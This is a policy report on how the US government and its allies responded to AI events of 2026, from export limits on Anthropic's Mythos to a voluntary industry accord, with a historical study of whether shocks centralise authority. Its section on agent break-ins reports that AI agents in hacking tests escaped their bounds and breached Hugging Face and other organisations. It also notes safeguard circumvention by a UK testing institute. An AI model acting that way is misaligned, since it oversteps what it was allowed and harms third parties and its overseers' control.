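The European Commission confirmed its agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos. Eleven days later, the Commerce Department's letter made it illegal to give any foreign national access to the newest version without an American licence, and the agreement could not override that. European officials and other allies told Washington or the press they were frustrated at depending on American decisions, according to Semafor.

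The administration worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. This helps explain why the list of 26 June contained American institutions, although the United States is a military ally of South Korea and many of the foreign Glasswing partners were in friendly countries.

Britain was in a better position than the Commission at first, because its AI Security Institute had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. InfoQ reports that the institute had made progress towards a general method of getting round them. The letter still applied to British testers, as it did to all other non-Americans. Britain's broader response, its October security plans, gave the institute no power to demand access.

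Order 14409 does not mention allied governments. They might qualify as "trusted partners", but Axios found no clear answer when it looked into this in August (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not respond.

### The framework of 1 August

The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by the deadline, but did not publish it. The order requires secrecy for the benchmark but not for the framework. An official told Axios that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the government would broadcast them (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

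On 4 August officials went through the framework with a group of companies that included Meta and Nvidia. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that those present agreed to it. Uninvited companies did not know what it contained, and the White House had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

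The public knows about the framework through people who attended the meetings or heard about them. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports from their accounts that it covers models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During a 30-day review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release instead of early versions.

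The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download. That leaves out leading Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and any similar American ones. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at a lobbying firm, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). He is probably right, since their developers release them freely and don't need Washington's approval. But developers cannot withdraw an open model if a test after release finds dangerous skills, so a review before release would be more useful for open models than for closed ones.

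Axios' sources also said that officials from several parts of the administration would take part in each review, with no single office in charge, which suggests that the NSA had not fully taken over. The NSA director still controlled the classified threshold, which officials would share with developers only "as appropriate". A company might therefore have to ask the government whether a model was covered and accept the answer without seeing the threshold.

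### The arguments over the order

Supporters of the order thought a modest, settled procedure was better than none. Five days after the cancelled ceremony, Frazier and Rozenshtein, who had only the draft, called it about as mild as a serious response to the risk could be, since it was voluntary and mostly concerned the government's own networks. They argued that without a procedure, officials would still get involved, but through private channels and on terms that changed from case to case. They predicted that a government without one would overreach when a dangerous model appeared.

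The opponents had several objections besides delay. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, said it was uncertain whether CAISI had enough staff to review every model, since companies had recently released six in three months. Officials who help choose which companies get a model early can also favour some businesses over others, and a company left off the list may be slower to repair its software. Frazier and Rozenshtein acknowledged these drawbacks but thought them worth accepting. The Congressional Research Service warned that a government store of sensitive details about many advanced models would attract spies and hackers, a risk neither side had stressed.

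Other critics thought the order was too weak. Bannon's group had wanted mandatory tests, and the order gives the public no way to judge the voluntary ones. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* says that only participating companies would know the framework's details, and those companies have the most to gain from an easy review.

TechTarget doubts that companies that sell to federal agencies, or hope to, could realistically refuse the review. A source told Axios that the framework relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Companies had more reason to want that after Lutnick's letter in June took two products off the market in an afternoon.

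Both sides could cite the events of June as support. Sacks had reportedly feared that a voluntary system would become a licensing system, and within two weeks of the signing Anthropic needed a licence. Frazier and Rozenshtein had predicted improvised overreach, and an unexplained letter based on a disputed reading of the law fits that description well. Their argument holds up better, because Lutnick relied on a 2018 statute and existing export rules and could have sent the same letter without Order 14409. Cancelling the order permanently would have spared companies a voluntary review but left the Commerce Department's powers over them unchanged.

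Despite the letter, Anthropic said on the day it shut off its models that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute with a fair and transparent process. Such a statute would have given the government more formal power than Order 14409 did, but would probably have made it harder for one official to use that power alone.

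## What did governments do after AI agents broke into real systems?

Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models, disclosed a break-in on 16 July 2026. Four days later OpenAI found that its AI agents had probably carried it out. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps with little human guidance. These agents were taking a test of their hacking skills and were not supposed to reach anything outside it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack.

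Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, and it disclosed another incident in September. Meta and Google disclosed breaches too, and an AI agent gained access to an Australian government portal. With Mythos, officials had been reacting mostly to what a model might do, but these incidents had victims and involved several leading companies.

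Unusually, some of the companies asked for restraint and the president resisted. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned of a possible "loss of control" over AI and called for slower development of new models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. Trump blamed "negative forces" for such concerns and repeatedly called warnings about AI a hoax, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

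Voters' views were closer to Amodei's. The Hindustan Times article *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reports a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 per cent wanted stricter safeguards on AI and 73 per cent would oppose a new data centre in their community. Many worried about electricity prices and jobs, so the break-ins were only part of the pressure on the White House, which also faced congressional elections on 3 November.

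The administration took four steps between 29 September and 5 November.

| Step | Legal power over AI companies | Who receives its reports |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord, 29 September | None; the companies made voluntary promises | Each company's own board |
| Order renaming AI, 29 September | None; it governs the wording of federal agencies | Nobody, though the president's science adviser must propose a legal definition |
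| Super Intelligence Force, 4 October | None of its own | Trump and his chief of staff |
| Justice Department task force, memo of 13 October, announced 5 November | Nothing new; the department could already sue and prosecute | The attorney general |

### The White House Accord

Trump signed the accord, titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", at the White House with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company promised four layers of controls and audits. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the document.

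1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. The monitoring covers cyber, biological and chemical threats, and the company must ensure that its models don't hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
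4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and ensures that problems are fixed.

The promise about hacking clearly responds to the summer's events, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the accord to the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The promise also covers a stage of development that the government's existing review could miss. Under the White House's Order 14409, officials see a model shortly before its release to trusted partners. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so that review might have come too late.

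The audit is the accord's weak point. The accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company picks its own auditor, who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". A company with undemanding controls could pass, because the auditor does not assess whether the controls are good enough. The companies did agree to meet regularly to set common standards, which might eventually close this gap.

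None of the four layers sends an auditor's findings beyond the board to a public official, and no official can act on them if the board does nothing. A board committee's independence also has limits. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so he can replace directors who displease him.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally binding. Vice President JD Vance praised the choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law over time, and that they would carry them out whether or not anyone required it.

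A public promise can also have legal consequences that the company did not intend. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can pursue companies that deceive their customers, and has done so to firms that broke their own privacy policies. A company that advertised audits it never carried out might face a similar case. Such a case would punish the false claim but would not let the FTC decide whether a model was safe enough to train or sell.

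The accord originally had no timetable. On 3 December members of the administration's task force met the signatories and announced dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will introduce controls against unexpected access to other systems. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place. The companies will also "aim" for their board committees to meet by then.

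These dates make the accord easier to check, since an outsider can see whether a company has hired an auditor. They also show that officials can get companies to commit to dates through voluntary meetings. But the White House announced no penalty for missing a date, and the standards due in January are internal to the companies.

At the same meeting, officials and companies also tried to calm a separate worry about encryption, repeating the government's view that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". The administration would have had little reason to say this if it wanted to use fear to gain power over the companies.

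### A new name for AI

The renaming order has little legal effect because the new term keeps the old definition for now. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, agencies must use the new term in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but they need not revise old regulations, contracts or grants.

Trump had given a reason a week earlier, when he told the United Nations General Assembly that the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake". The order says the old term understates what current systems can do. Hindustan Times interprets the change as an attempt to improve AI's public image, which fits the timing.

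The part that could carry legal weight instructs the president's science adviser to propose, within 60 days, a federal definition for Congress to enact. His proposal must address whether the new definition should replace the one in existing law. If Congress adopted a narrower definition, some systems could fall outside laws that now cover them, while a broader one could bring more systems under those laws.

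The 60 days ended on 28 November. That day Trump claimed that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, would soon make the new term mandatory, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*. In October he had declared that the White House considered people who said "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". If the SEC did require the term, this would be companies' first duty under the renaming, and it would cover only the wording they use. The SEC would normally have to propose the rule and invite comments before making it binding.

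### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Force, under intelligence director Jay Clayton, on social media on 4 October. It is meant to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI, as well as the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. Most of this work is promotion and consultation, and the Force can only make recommendations.

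The Force's members have powers of their own, though. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The FTC can investigate companies and the Pentagon is a major customer, so the Force's suggestions may be harder to refuse than its legal status implies.

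Fortune does not mention anyone from the Commerce Department, though its list may be incomplete. If Commerce is not represented, the Force leaves out the officials with the most experience testing models and the department that has restricted a model.

Coordination moved up to the president, with Clayton, an intelligence official, running it for him. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, which places it closer to the White House than to the intelligence agencies. The choice of Clayton looks like another move towards the security agencies, although his post gives him no authority over private American companies.

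Clayton's time as SEC chair, from 2017 to 2020, may matter more than his current title. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that he may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. American stockbrokers already must follow the rules of such an organisation, FINRA, a private body that can fine them or expel them from the business. FINRA's power rests on a statute, and the SEC supervises it and approves most of its rules.

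An AI body without that legal support would be much weaker, since a company that disliked its rules could leave. If Congress made membership compulsory and gave an agency the power to supervise the body, self-regulation could provide real oversight even though companies ran the body day to day. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, also wants the Force to deal with the security of openly released models and talks between the United States and China, according to Daws. A body made up of American companies could do little about either.

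The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported just before the announcement of the Force that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. It is unclear whether the Force is that board under another name or whether he plans both.

### The Justice Department task force

Attorney General Todd Blanche's department could already prosecute people, sue companies and ask courts for search warrants before the task force existed. The memo of 13 October mainly changes how the department organises its use of these powers.

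According to National Law Review, the task force will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, stop offices from working against each other, and recommend which kinds of case to prioritise. It will also write guidance on prosecutions, advise on new laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation", and act as the department's main contact with Clayton's Force. Its co-chairs are two senior officials, Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, and MeriTalk lists the FBI and the department's criminal, civil, antitrust and national security divisions among its members.

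The memo focuses on protecting American leadership in AI from compromise, and on misuse of the technology by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. It treats AI companies as possible victims at least as much as possible offenders. It also mentions unlawful conduct by corporations, but the summer's incidents would be difficult to prosecute because the main federal hacking law usually requires proof that someone meant to enter a system without permission. That is hard to show if a company's agents did it against the company's wishes.

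The task force may influence companies through its planned guidance on "compliance measures". American prosecutors often consider how well a company tried to prevent wrongdoing when they decide whether to charge it. If the guidance treats the accord's four layers as the normal standard of care, a company that ignored them would face more legal risk after an incident, even though they are voluntary promises that no legislature voted for.

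The clearest shift of authority is inside the department. When the task force asks, federal prosecutors around the country should tell it before they open an investigation involving AI, bring charges or settle a case. The memo doesn't appear to require the task force's approval. National Law Review still expects the notices to slow investigations, and notes that they give companies' lawyers another office where they can argue their case. More central coordination could therefore reduce pressure on AI companies, at least where a local prosecutor was keen to act.

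The task force also absorbs an AI task force that the previous attorney general, Pam Bondi, announced in January 2026. That one resulted from Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, so the new task force takes over a campaign that began months before any agent broke into Hugging Face.

### States, regulators and foreign governments

State laws are harder for a company to ignore than the accord. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois has a law on AI audits, whereas the accord relies on each company's promises about them. California legislators have also considered outside checks on AI in SB 813 and AB 1405.

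Some of these measures predate the incidents. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, more than six months before the Hugging Face attack. The break-ins probably made such laws easier to defend. The voluntary accord cannot override them, so companies that signed it must still obey New York's rules when they do business there.

An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach in September. The FTC can demand documents and sue companies. A congressional committee can compel testimony, but it cannot order anyone to stop training a model.

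Ferguson's seat on the Force complicates the FTC inquiry because he now helps coordinate the government's relations with companies that his own agency is investigating. His dual role could give the Force better information and make its requests more persuasive. It could also lead the commission to go easier on companies that cooperate with the White House.

The European Commission also asked companies for information. Its requests carry more weight than the accord because the Commission has been able to fine makers of general-purpose models since August 2026. Australia held a hearing. Both had their own interest in the answers. An agent that escapes from a test in the United States can reach a computer anywhere, as the access to the Australian portal showed, so an American company's promise to its own board does little for other governments.

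### Coordination or control

After the break-ins, the US government centralised the coordination of its own AI work but took hardly any control over AI companies. None of the four federal steps lets an official inspect a model, impose a condition on it or stop its training. The Force puts several departments' work on AI under one chairman who reports to the president, and the Justice Department's task force does something similar for prosecutors. Both changes restrict the officials being coordinated more than they restrict the companies.

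After agents had entered other organisations' systems, the administration mainly responded by asking the companies to supervise themselves. In June, by contrast, the Commerce Department had made Anthropic take two products off the market because of a disputed report about their safeguards. One reason for the difference may be that several leading companies were now involved. Restricting all of them would have slowed the whole American industry, which Trump refused to do. In June the government was dealing with a single firm it had already quarrelled with.

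A second reason is that export controls were a poor fit. They restrict who may receive a technology, but the problem this time was what agents did during a company's own tests. To prevent that, a government would need power over how companies train and test their models. Congress could create that power by statute, but an official could not easily find it in an existing export rule.

The argument that officials were beginning to gain control rests on how they used their access. Within ten weeks of the signing, they had obtained dates from all six companies for promises that originally had none. The companies also knew from Anthropic's experience what the government could do to a firm that seemed uncooperative. Such informal pressure can be effective, but it is hard to observe, and the companies had already said they would take the steps for which they accepted dates.

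The Force's recommendations are due about 1 February 2027, one day after the companies' last deadline. Clayton will therefore have to advise on self-regulation before the new auditors have had much time to find anything. A statute making the accord binding or overriding the state laws would need a majority in both houses of the new Congress, which was elected on 3 November and first meets on 3 January.

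## Does a surprise reliably centralise authority?

The agent break-ins of 2026 did more harm than Mythos, yet the US government responded to them less forcefully. If surprises reliably centralised authority, the more harmful one should have produced the stronger response. Political scientists have studied since the 1980s why some shocks change policy and others don't, mostly by looking at oil spills, floods and earthquakes.

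### How a shock pushes decisions upwards

Most disaster policy researchers use the political scientist Thomas Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event, which *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) sets out. Such an event is sudden and rare, it does harm or reveals that harm is possible, and the harm falls on an identifiable place or group. Officials and the public learn of it at practically the same moment, so officials have little time to prepare an answer in private.

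Birkland calls these events "potential" because many of them change nothing. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998), he found that most of the disasters and accidents he studied did change which issues dominated debate in their field. New policy is much harder to achieve. School shootings in the United States draw enormous attention but seldom lead to new laws, because each side promotes its own explanation. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, by contrast, ended a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year.

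John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* offers an explanation for the difference. Kingdon thought that problems, proposals and politics usually develop in separate streams. A policy window opens when they meet, which requires a recognised problem, a proposal already worked out and a favourable political mood. For example, Canes-Wrone, Howell and Lewis recount in *Toward a Broader Understanding of Presidential Power* that proposals for a Department of Homeland Security had circulated in Congress since the Clinton years. The attacks of 11 September 2001 made them urgent, and Republican gains in the 2002 elections helped settle the remaining disputes in President George W. Bush's favour. Congress created the department that November.

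Kingdon's theory doesn't require the new policy to be more centralised than the old one. Centralisation depends on who is paying attention. Specialists usually run a policy field among themselves, which Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones called a policy monopoly. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that a monopoly controls both how people define an issue and which institutions deal with it. Bad publicity can break the monopoly. Birkland (2019) argues in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* that an event can then move the issue from specialists, who work on many questions in parallel, to national leaders, who take up a few at a time. Rinehart, who had worked on AI policy for nearly a decade, recalls someone from the national security world telling him that "no one cared about AI until Mythos".

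A decision can therefore move up because more powerful people take an interest in it, and it may move down again when they lose interest. One event often doesn't hold their interest. DeLeo and colleagues cite research finding that windows for policy change tend to open as experience of a problem accumulates. In 1957, for example, the Soviet Union launched a second, heavier satellite and the American Vanguard rocket exploded, both within nine weeks of the first Sputnik.

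### Presidents can act first

Presidents gain more from a crisis than legislators do because they can act before anyone else. *Unilateral Action and Presidential Power* (Moe and Howell, 1999) argues that the US Constitution leaves the president's powers vague, and that presidents use this vagueness to change policy without warning. Congress and the courts then have to reverse a change that has already been made, and if they can't agree on how to respond, the new policy stays in place.

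A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how much this matters. Suppose AI rules can range from 0 (none) to 10 (very strict). The current rules are at 1, the middle member of Congress wants 4, and the president wants 9. Just over a third of members want 6 or more, which is enough to uphold a veto.

On a scale where higher numbers mean stricter rules, if Congress alone can make the rules, it passes a law at 4, and the president signs it because he prefers 4 to the current 1. If he can act by executive order, he sets the rules at 6 instead. Most members would like to go back to 4, but he would veto their bill, and the members who want 6 or more would uphold the veto. He cannot safely go to 7, because members who want exactly 6 might then join the others to override him. Acting alone therefore moves the rules two points closer to what he wants. A president who wants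 looser rules than Congress does has the same advantage, as Trump showed when he revoked Biden's AI order. The power to act quickly helps presidents get the rules they want, whether or not those rules increase control.

Secrecy gives them a further advantage in security matters. Canes-Wrone and her co-authors studied 407 federal agencies founded between 1946 and 2000, looking for four features that make an agency easier for a president to control:

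- a single head instead of a commission;
- no rule that appointees must come from both parties;
- no fixed terms, so that the president can dismiss the head at any time;
- a place in the cabinet or the president's own office.

Agencies for defence and foreign affairs were 27 percentage points more likely to have all four, after adjusting for other differences between the agencies. Canes-Wrone and colleagues attribute this partly to speed and partly to Congress knowing much less than the president about events abroad. Voters also hold presidents more responsible than legislators for foreign policy, so members of Congress have less reason to fight over it.

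The study found that war had no measurable effect on how agencies were designed. A general sense of emergency may therefore matter less than whether people see the subject as a security matter. If so, a surprise should centralise authority most when it makes people see a commercial technology as a national security issue. This fits the response to Mythos, which gave the director of the NSA the power to decide which models count as covered frontier models. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) expect similar responses if civilian agencies lack the staff to deal with AI threats. They warn that the military and intelligence agencies would then be an easy fallback, even though these agencies favour secrecy and have little experience of regulating American companies.

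Presidents do not always move first, however. The Journal of Politics Blog's *Why doesn´t Congress preempt the president´s unilateral policies?* describes many notable cases in which Congress had a chance to legislate before the president acted. In 1942, for example, members gave Franklin Roosevelt power over farm prices because they knew he would otherwise take it himself. The American orders on AI fit this description fairly well, since Congress could have passed a law on frontier models before either was signed. Biden signed his eleven months after ChatGPT's release, and Trump signed Order 14409 more than three years after the release.

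### Why new agencies often start weak

Terry Moe had earlier written a much less flattering account of how politicians design agencies. Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of students' notes on his 1989 chapter, quotes his claim that American bureaucracy "is not designed to be effective". He argued that an agency's opponents usually have enough votes to demand concessions, and they ask for changes that will weaken it, such as extra appeals or divided responsibilities. Its supporters weaken it too, because they fear losing the next election and so impose detailed rules that their successors will find hard to change. Moe thought both had happened to the federal workplace safety agency, where business won a fragmented structure and labour added clumsy rules to force the agency to act.

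Zegart's *Flawed by Design* applies similar reasoning to the security agencies the United States created in the late 1940s. Here the resistance came largely from other parts of the government. The Navy, War, State and Justice departments wanted to protect their own intelligence work, so the CIA began without the legal authority it needed for its role. Navy opposition left the Joint Chiefs of Staff with a weak design that lasted nearly forty years. The National Security Council was an accidental product of the same bargaining, but later presidents made it powerful by using loopholes in the law to rebuild its staff.

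Even when a president gets a large new department, it may not be for the reason he gives. Bush first opposed a homeland security department, then proposed one much bigger than anyone else's. *Crisis Bureaucracy* (Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast, 2006) argues that he wanted to avoid losing a fight in Congress and to change domestic policy. By giving existing agencies new security duties without more money, he forced them to do less of their old work. Bush's motives are hard to prove, but the effect on the agencies' budgets did not depend on them.

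The history of ARPA supports parts of both accounts. The Secretary of Defense created the agency within months of Sputnik over the objections of the Joint Chiefs, which is evidence against the idea that existing agencies can block a new rival. But the Air Force got much of the work back within two years of the launch. In 2026, critics of Order 14409 won a much shorter review period before Trump signed it.

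Speed matters most when a president announces something, but opponents have more influence afterwards. A new body needs money, staff and cooperation from agencies that stand to lose by it, and opponents can bargain over each of these. An existing power needs none of them. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic relied on laws and rules already in force, so companies had no draft to weaken. It was the harshest measure the US government took against an AI company that year. A government in a hurry will probably use a power it already has, even if that power fits the problem badly.

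### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an especially bold version of the claim in 2024. In *IV. The Project*, part of his series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the United States would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do most mental work at least as well as people.

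He expected a series of shocks to bring this about. AI would improve until leading scientists and officials agreed that AGI was close. The first terrifying demonstrations would follow, perhaps a model that helped novices make biological weapons or one that hacked critical systems on its own. The discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated American laboratories might add to the alarm. By 2026 or 2027 officials would ask whether they needed a new Manhattan Project. The leading companies would "voluntarily" merge their efforts, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

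Aschenbrenner presented this mainly as a prediction, although he also thought a government project was the only sane option. He argued that a private company could not protect its models from a determined foreign intelligence service, and that no chief executive should control such a powerful weapon. He didn't expect outright nationalisation, but thought the companies might work for the Pentagon much as Boeing does, or form a joint venture with it.

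Some of the shocks came roughly when he predicted. Mythos's hacking skills alarmed officials, and OpenAI's agents attacked a real company without anyone's instruction. The NSA now helps decide which models deserve review. Companies have made "voluntary" promises under pressure, as he expected. According to Leicht and Phillips-Robins, even David Sacks, who dismisses most warnings about AI, conceded that the cyber risks from Mythos were "more on the real side".

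But by December 2026 the project Aschenbrenner had forecast did not exist. The companies still competed with one another, owned their models and decided how to train them, and Congress had not funded a joint effort. The nearest thing to the spying scandal in his forecast was a set of complaints about Chinese firms. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI privately warned Washington that these firms were "distilling" their models, which means using one model's answers to train another. The complaints led to a lobbying campaign, which he had not expected. Amid talk of banning open models, Nvidia's chief executive published a letter in July against any restriction, and more than 100 companies signed it.

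His deadline is still more than a year away, so the forecast could come true. He allowed for so many forms of government involvement that it is hard to say exactly what would refute the forecast. He is already partly right if close cooperation with the security agencies is enough. But he also described a merged laboratory, a federal chain of command and money from Congress, so it is fairer to require all three, and almost none of that has happened.

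He seems to have been right that frightening demonstrations would get officials' attention, but wrong that officials would then agree on what to do. He thought fear of China would push Washington to take over AI development, but in May 2026 Sacks reportedly used that same fear to persuade Trump to leave the companies alone.

Covid, one of Aschenbrenner's main historical examples, is also weaker evidence than it looks. He recalled that officials ignored it in February 2020, then shut down the country and spent trillions within weeks. DeLeo and colleagues studied the first year of the response and concluded that the pandemic did not meet the usual definition of a focusing event, because experts had expected one and it spread over months. It dominated Congress's attention, but the government had not yet learned much from it that would help with similar threats. Emergency spending on that scale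 is evidence that a government can act quickly, but not that it will reorganise itself.

### The cases side by side

The table gives the time from each surprise to the government's first formal act, counting draft rules and voluntary agreements. The other columns describe the whole response. The first American act after ChatGPT was a set of voluntary safety commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House in July 2023.

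| Surprise and government | Kind of surprise | Time to first formal act | Main instruments | Direction of authority | Oversight or promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik, United States | Rival's demonstration | 5 weeks | Appointment, new agencies, statutes | From the armed services up to the defence secretary; civilian space work to NASA | Mostly promotion; oversight only within government |
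| Fifth Generation, United States | Rival's announced plan | About 2 years | Spending programme, antitrust statute | From government to firms | Promotion |
| Fifth Generation, Britain | Rival's announced plan | About 18 months | Spending programme | Research grants to a new central office | Promotion |
| AlphaGo, China | Foreign company's demonstration | 16 months | National plan | Goals to the centre; many decisions left to local governments and firms | Mostly promotion |
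| ChatGPT, Britain | Foreign company's demonstration | 5 months | Taskforce, later an institute | Up towards the prime minister | Oversight by consent |
| ChatGPT, European Union | Foreign company's demonstration | 6 months | Statute | From firms and member states to the Commission | Oversight |
| ChatGPT, China | Foreign company's demonstration | Under 5 months | Regulation | From firms to government | Oversight |
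| ChatGPT, United States | Domestic company's demonstration | Under 8 months | Voluntary commitments, executive order | From firms to government | Mostly oversight, through reports |
| DeepSeek, United States | Foreign company's demonstration | 11 days | Bans on government devices | None | Neither |
| Mythos, United States | Domestic company's demonstration | 4 weeks | Testing agreements, executive order, company letter | Sideways to the NSA; from firms to government | Oversight |
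| Agent break-ins, United States | Incident | 11 weeks | Voluntary accord, task forces | Coordination up to the president | Companies' own oversight |

Nine of the eleven responses centralised something, by a generous count that includes Britain's new office for research grants and China's national goals for AI. Officials gained binding power over companies in only four cases: the European Union, China and the United States after ChatGPT, and the United States again after Mythos.

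This report began with a guess that a demonstration by a rival would lead mostly to spending, and one by a domestic company mostly to control. The table supports about half of this. No surprise from a rival government gave officials new power over private companies. But DeepSeek did not lead to a large spending programme, and the European Union and China tightened control after a foreign company's product appeared. Brussels could set conditions for selling in its market, and Beijing could license the Chinese companies that were copying ChatGPT. Whether a government can regulate the companies involved seems to matter more than where the surprise came from.

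But timing could also explain this pattern. All four cases of binding control came in 2023 or later, when a few companies were selling powerful AI to the public. In 1957 there was no private satellite industry to regulate, so the lack of new controls after Sputnik is weak evidence of what Eisenhower would have done if there had been one.

A quick first response does not indicate a strong one. The quickest responses were bans covering government devices and voluntary testing agreements. The Commerce Department's letter came about two months after Mythos, which was unusually fast for a binding measure. EU negotiators took a year to agree on binding rules, and the Commission did not get the power to enforce them until 2026.

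### The surprises that people forget

The table leaves out surprises that few people remember because governments did little about them. One example is China's test in the summer of 2021 of a nuclear-capable hypersonic missile that circled the Earth. Hypersonic missiles fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can be very difficult to intercept. The test reportedly surprised Washington, although the missile missed its target by more than 30 kilometres. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called the test "very close" to a Sputnik moment, according to AFP's *Chinese hypersonic test like a "Sputnik moment"* (2021).

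A week later, Milley explained why he did not think China's hypersonic missile test was a true Sputnik moment. Bertuca (2021), in *Milley says China's 'very significant' hypersonic test creates 'strategic instability'*, reports his reasoning that the Soviet satellite was entirely new in 1957, while the United States had been working on hypersonic missiles for years. This is not very convincing because the United States had also been working on satellites for years before Sputnik. A better explanation is that the public could not see or hear the missile. Anyone with a suitable radio could pick up Sputnik's beeps, whereas Americans learned of the Chinese test from a newspaper about two months later. Congress created no new agency comparable to NASA or ARPA.

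OpenAI's GPT-2 looked much more like Mythos. In February 2019 the company announced a model that could write fluent paragraphs but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it for fake news and spam. An OpenAI official testified at a congressional hearing on faked media that June. OpenAI released the full model in November, and no government is known to have delayed it or demanded a test. President Trump had signed an order on AI three days before the announcement, so it was not a response to GPT-2, and it mainly promoted research. In both 2019 and 2026 a company said its own model was too dangerous to release, so such a warning alone does not make a government act.

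Four of the six American responses in the table centralised something. Adding the missile test and GPT-2 lowers the share to four out of eight.

There may be many more forgotten cases, and counting them could substantially change the estimated rate of centralisation. Suppose historians remember eight surprises, six of which centralised authority, a rate of 75 per cent. If they remember 90 per cent of the surprises that centralised authority but only 30 per cent of those that did not, the six remembered cases of centralisation imply about 6.7 actual ones (6 ÷ 0.9), and the other two also imply about 6.7 (2 ÷ 0.3). The true rate would then be 50 per cent.

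These memory rates are invented, nobody knows the real ones, and the answer depends heavily on them. If historians remembered 60 per cent of the surprises that changed nothing, the true rate would be 67 per cent, and if they remembered 10 per cent, it would be 25 per cent. The same correction, at the original memory rates, would lower the table's nine out of eleven to 60 per cent, although four of those rows concern a single surprise.

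A better count would need a list of surprises drawn up without looking at what followed them. Birkland admits that his theory is "retrodictive", because nobody can tell how strong a focusing event was until its effects appear. He has usually looked for those effects over two years. A researcher could list every technology that a senior official called a Sputnik moment within a month of its appearance, then check two years later what had changed. Officials' labels would still be an imperfect guide. DeLeo and colleagues note that calling an event unforeseeable shifts blame from people to chance, which gives officials a reason to exaggerate their surprise.

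A list of events called "Sputnik moments" would probably be long. Hudson Institute's *The Sputnik Moment*, a study of hypersonic weapons and the events of 1957, observes that people came to use the phrase for any strategically important new technology that appeared suddenly. But it says there has been no true Sputnik moment since the first. If that is right, the usual argument from Sputnik rests on a single case.

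### Strong and weak responses

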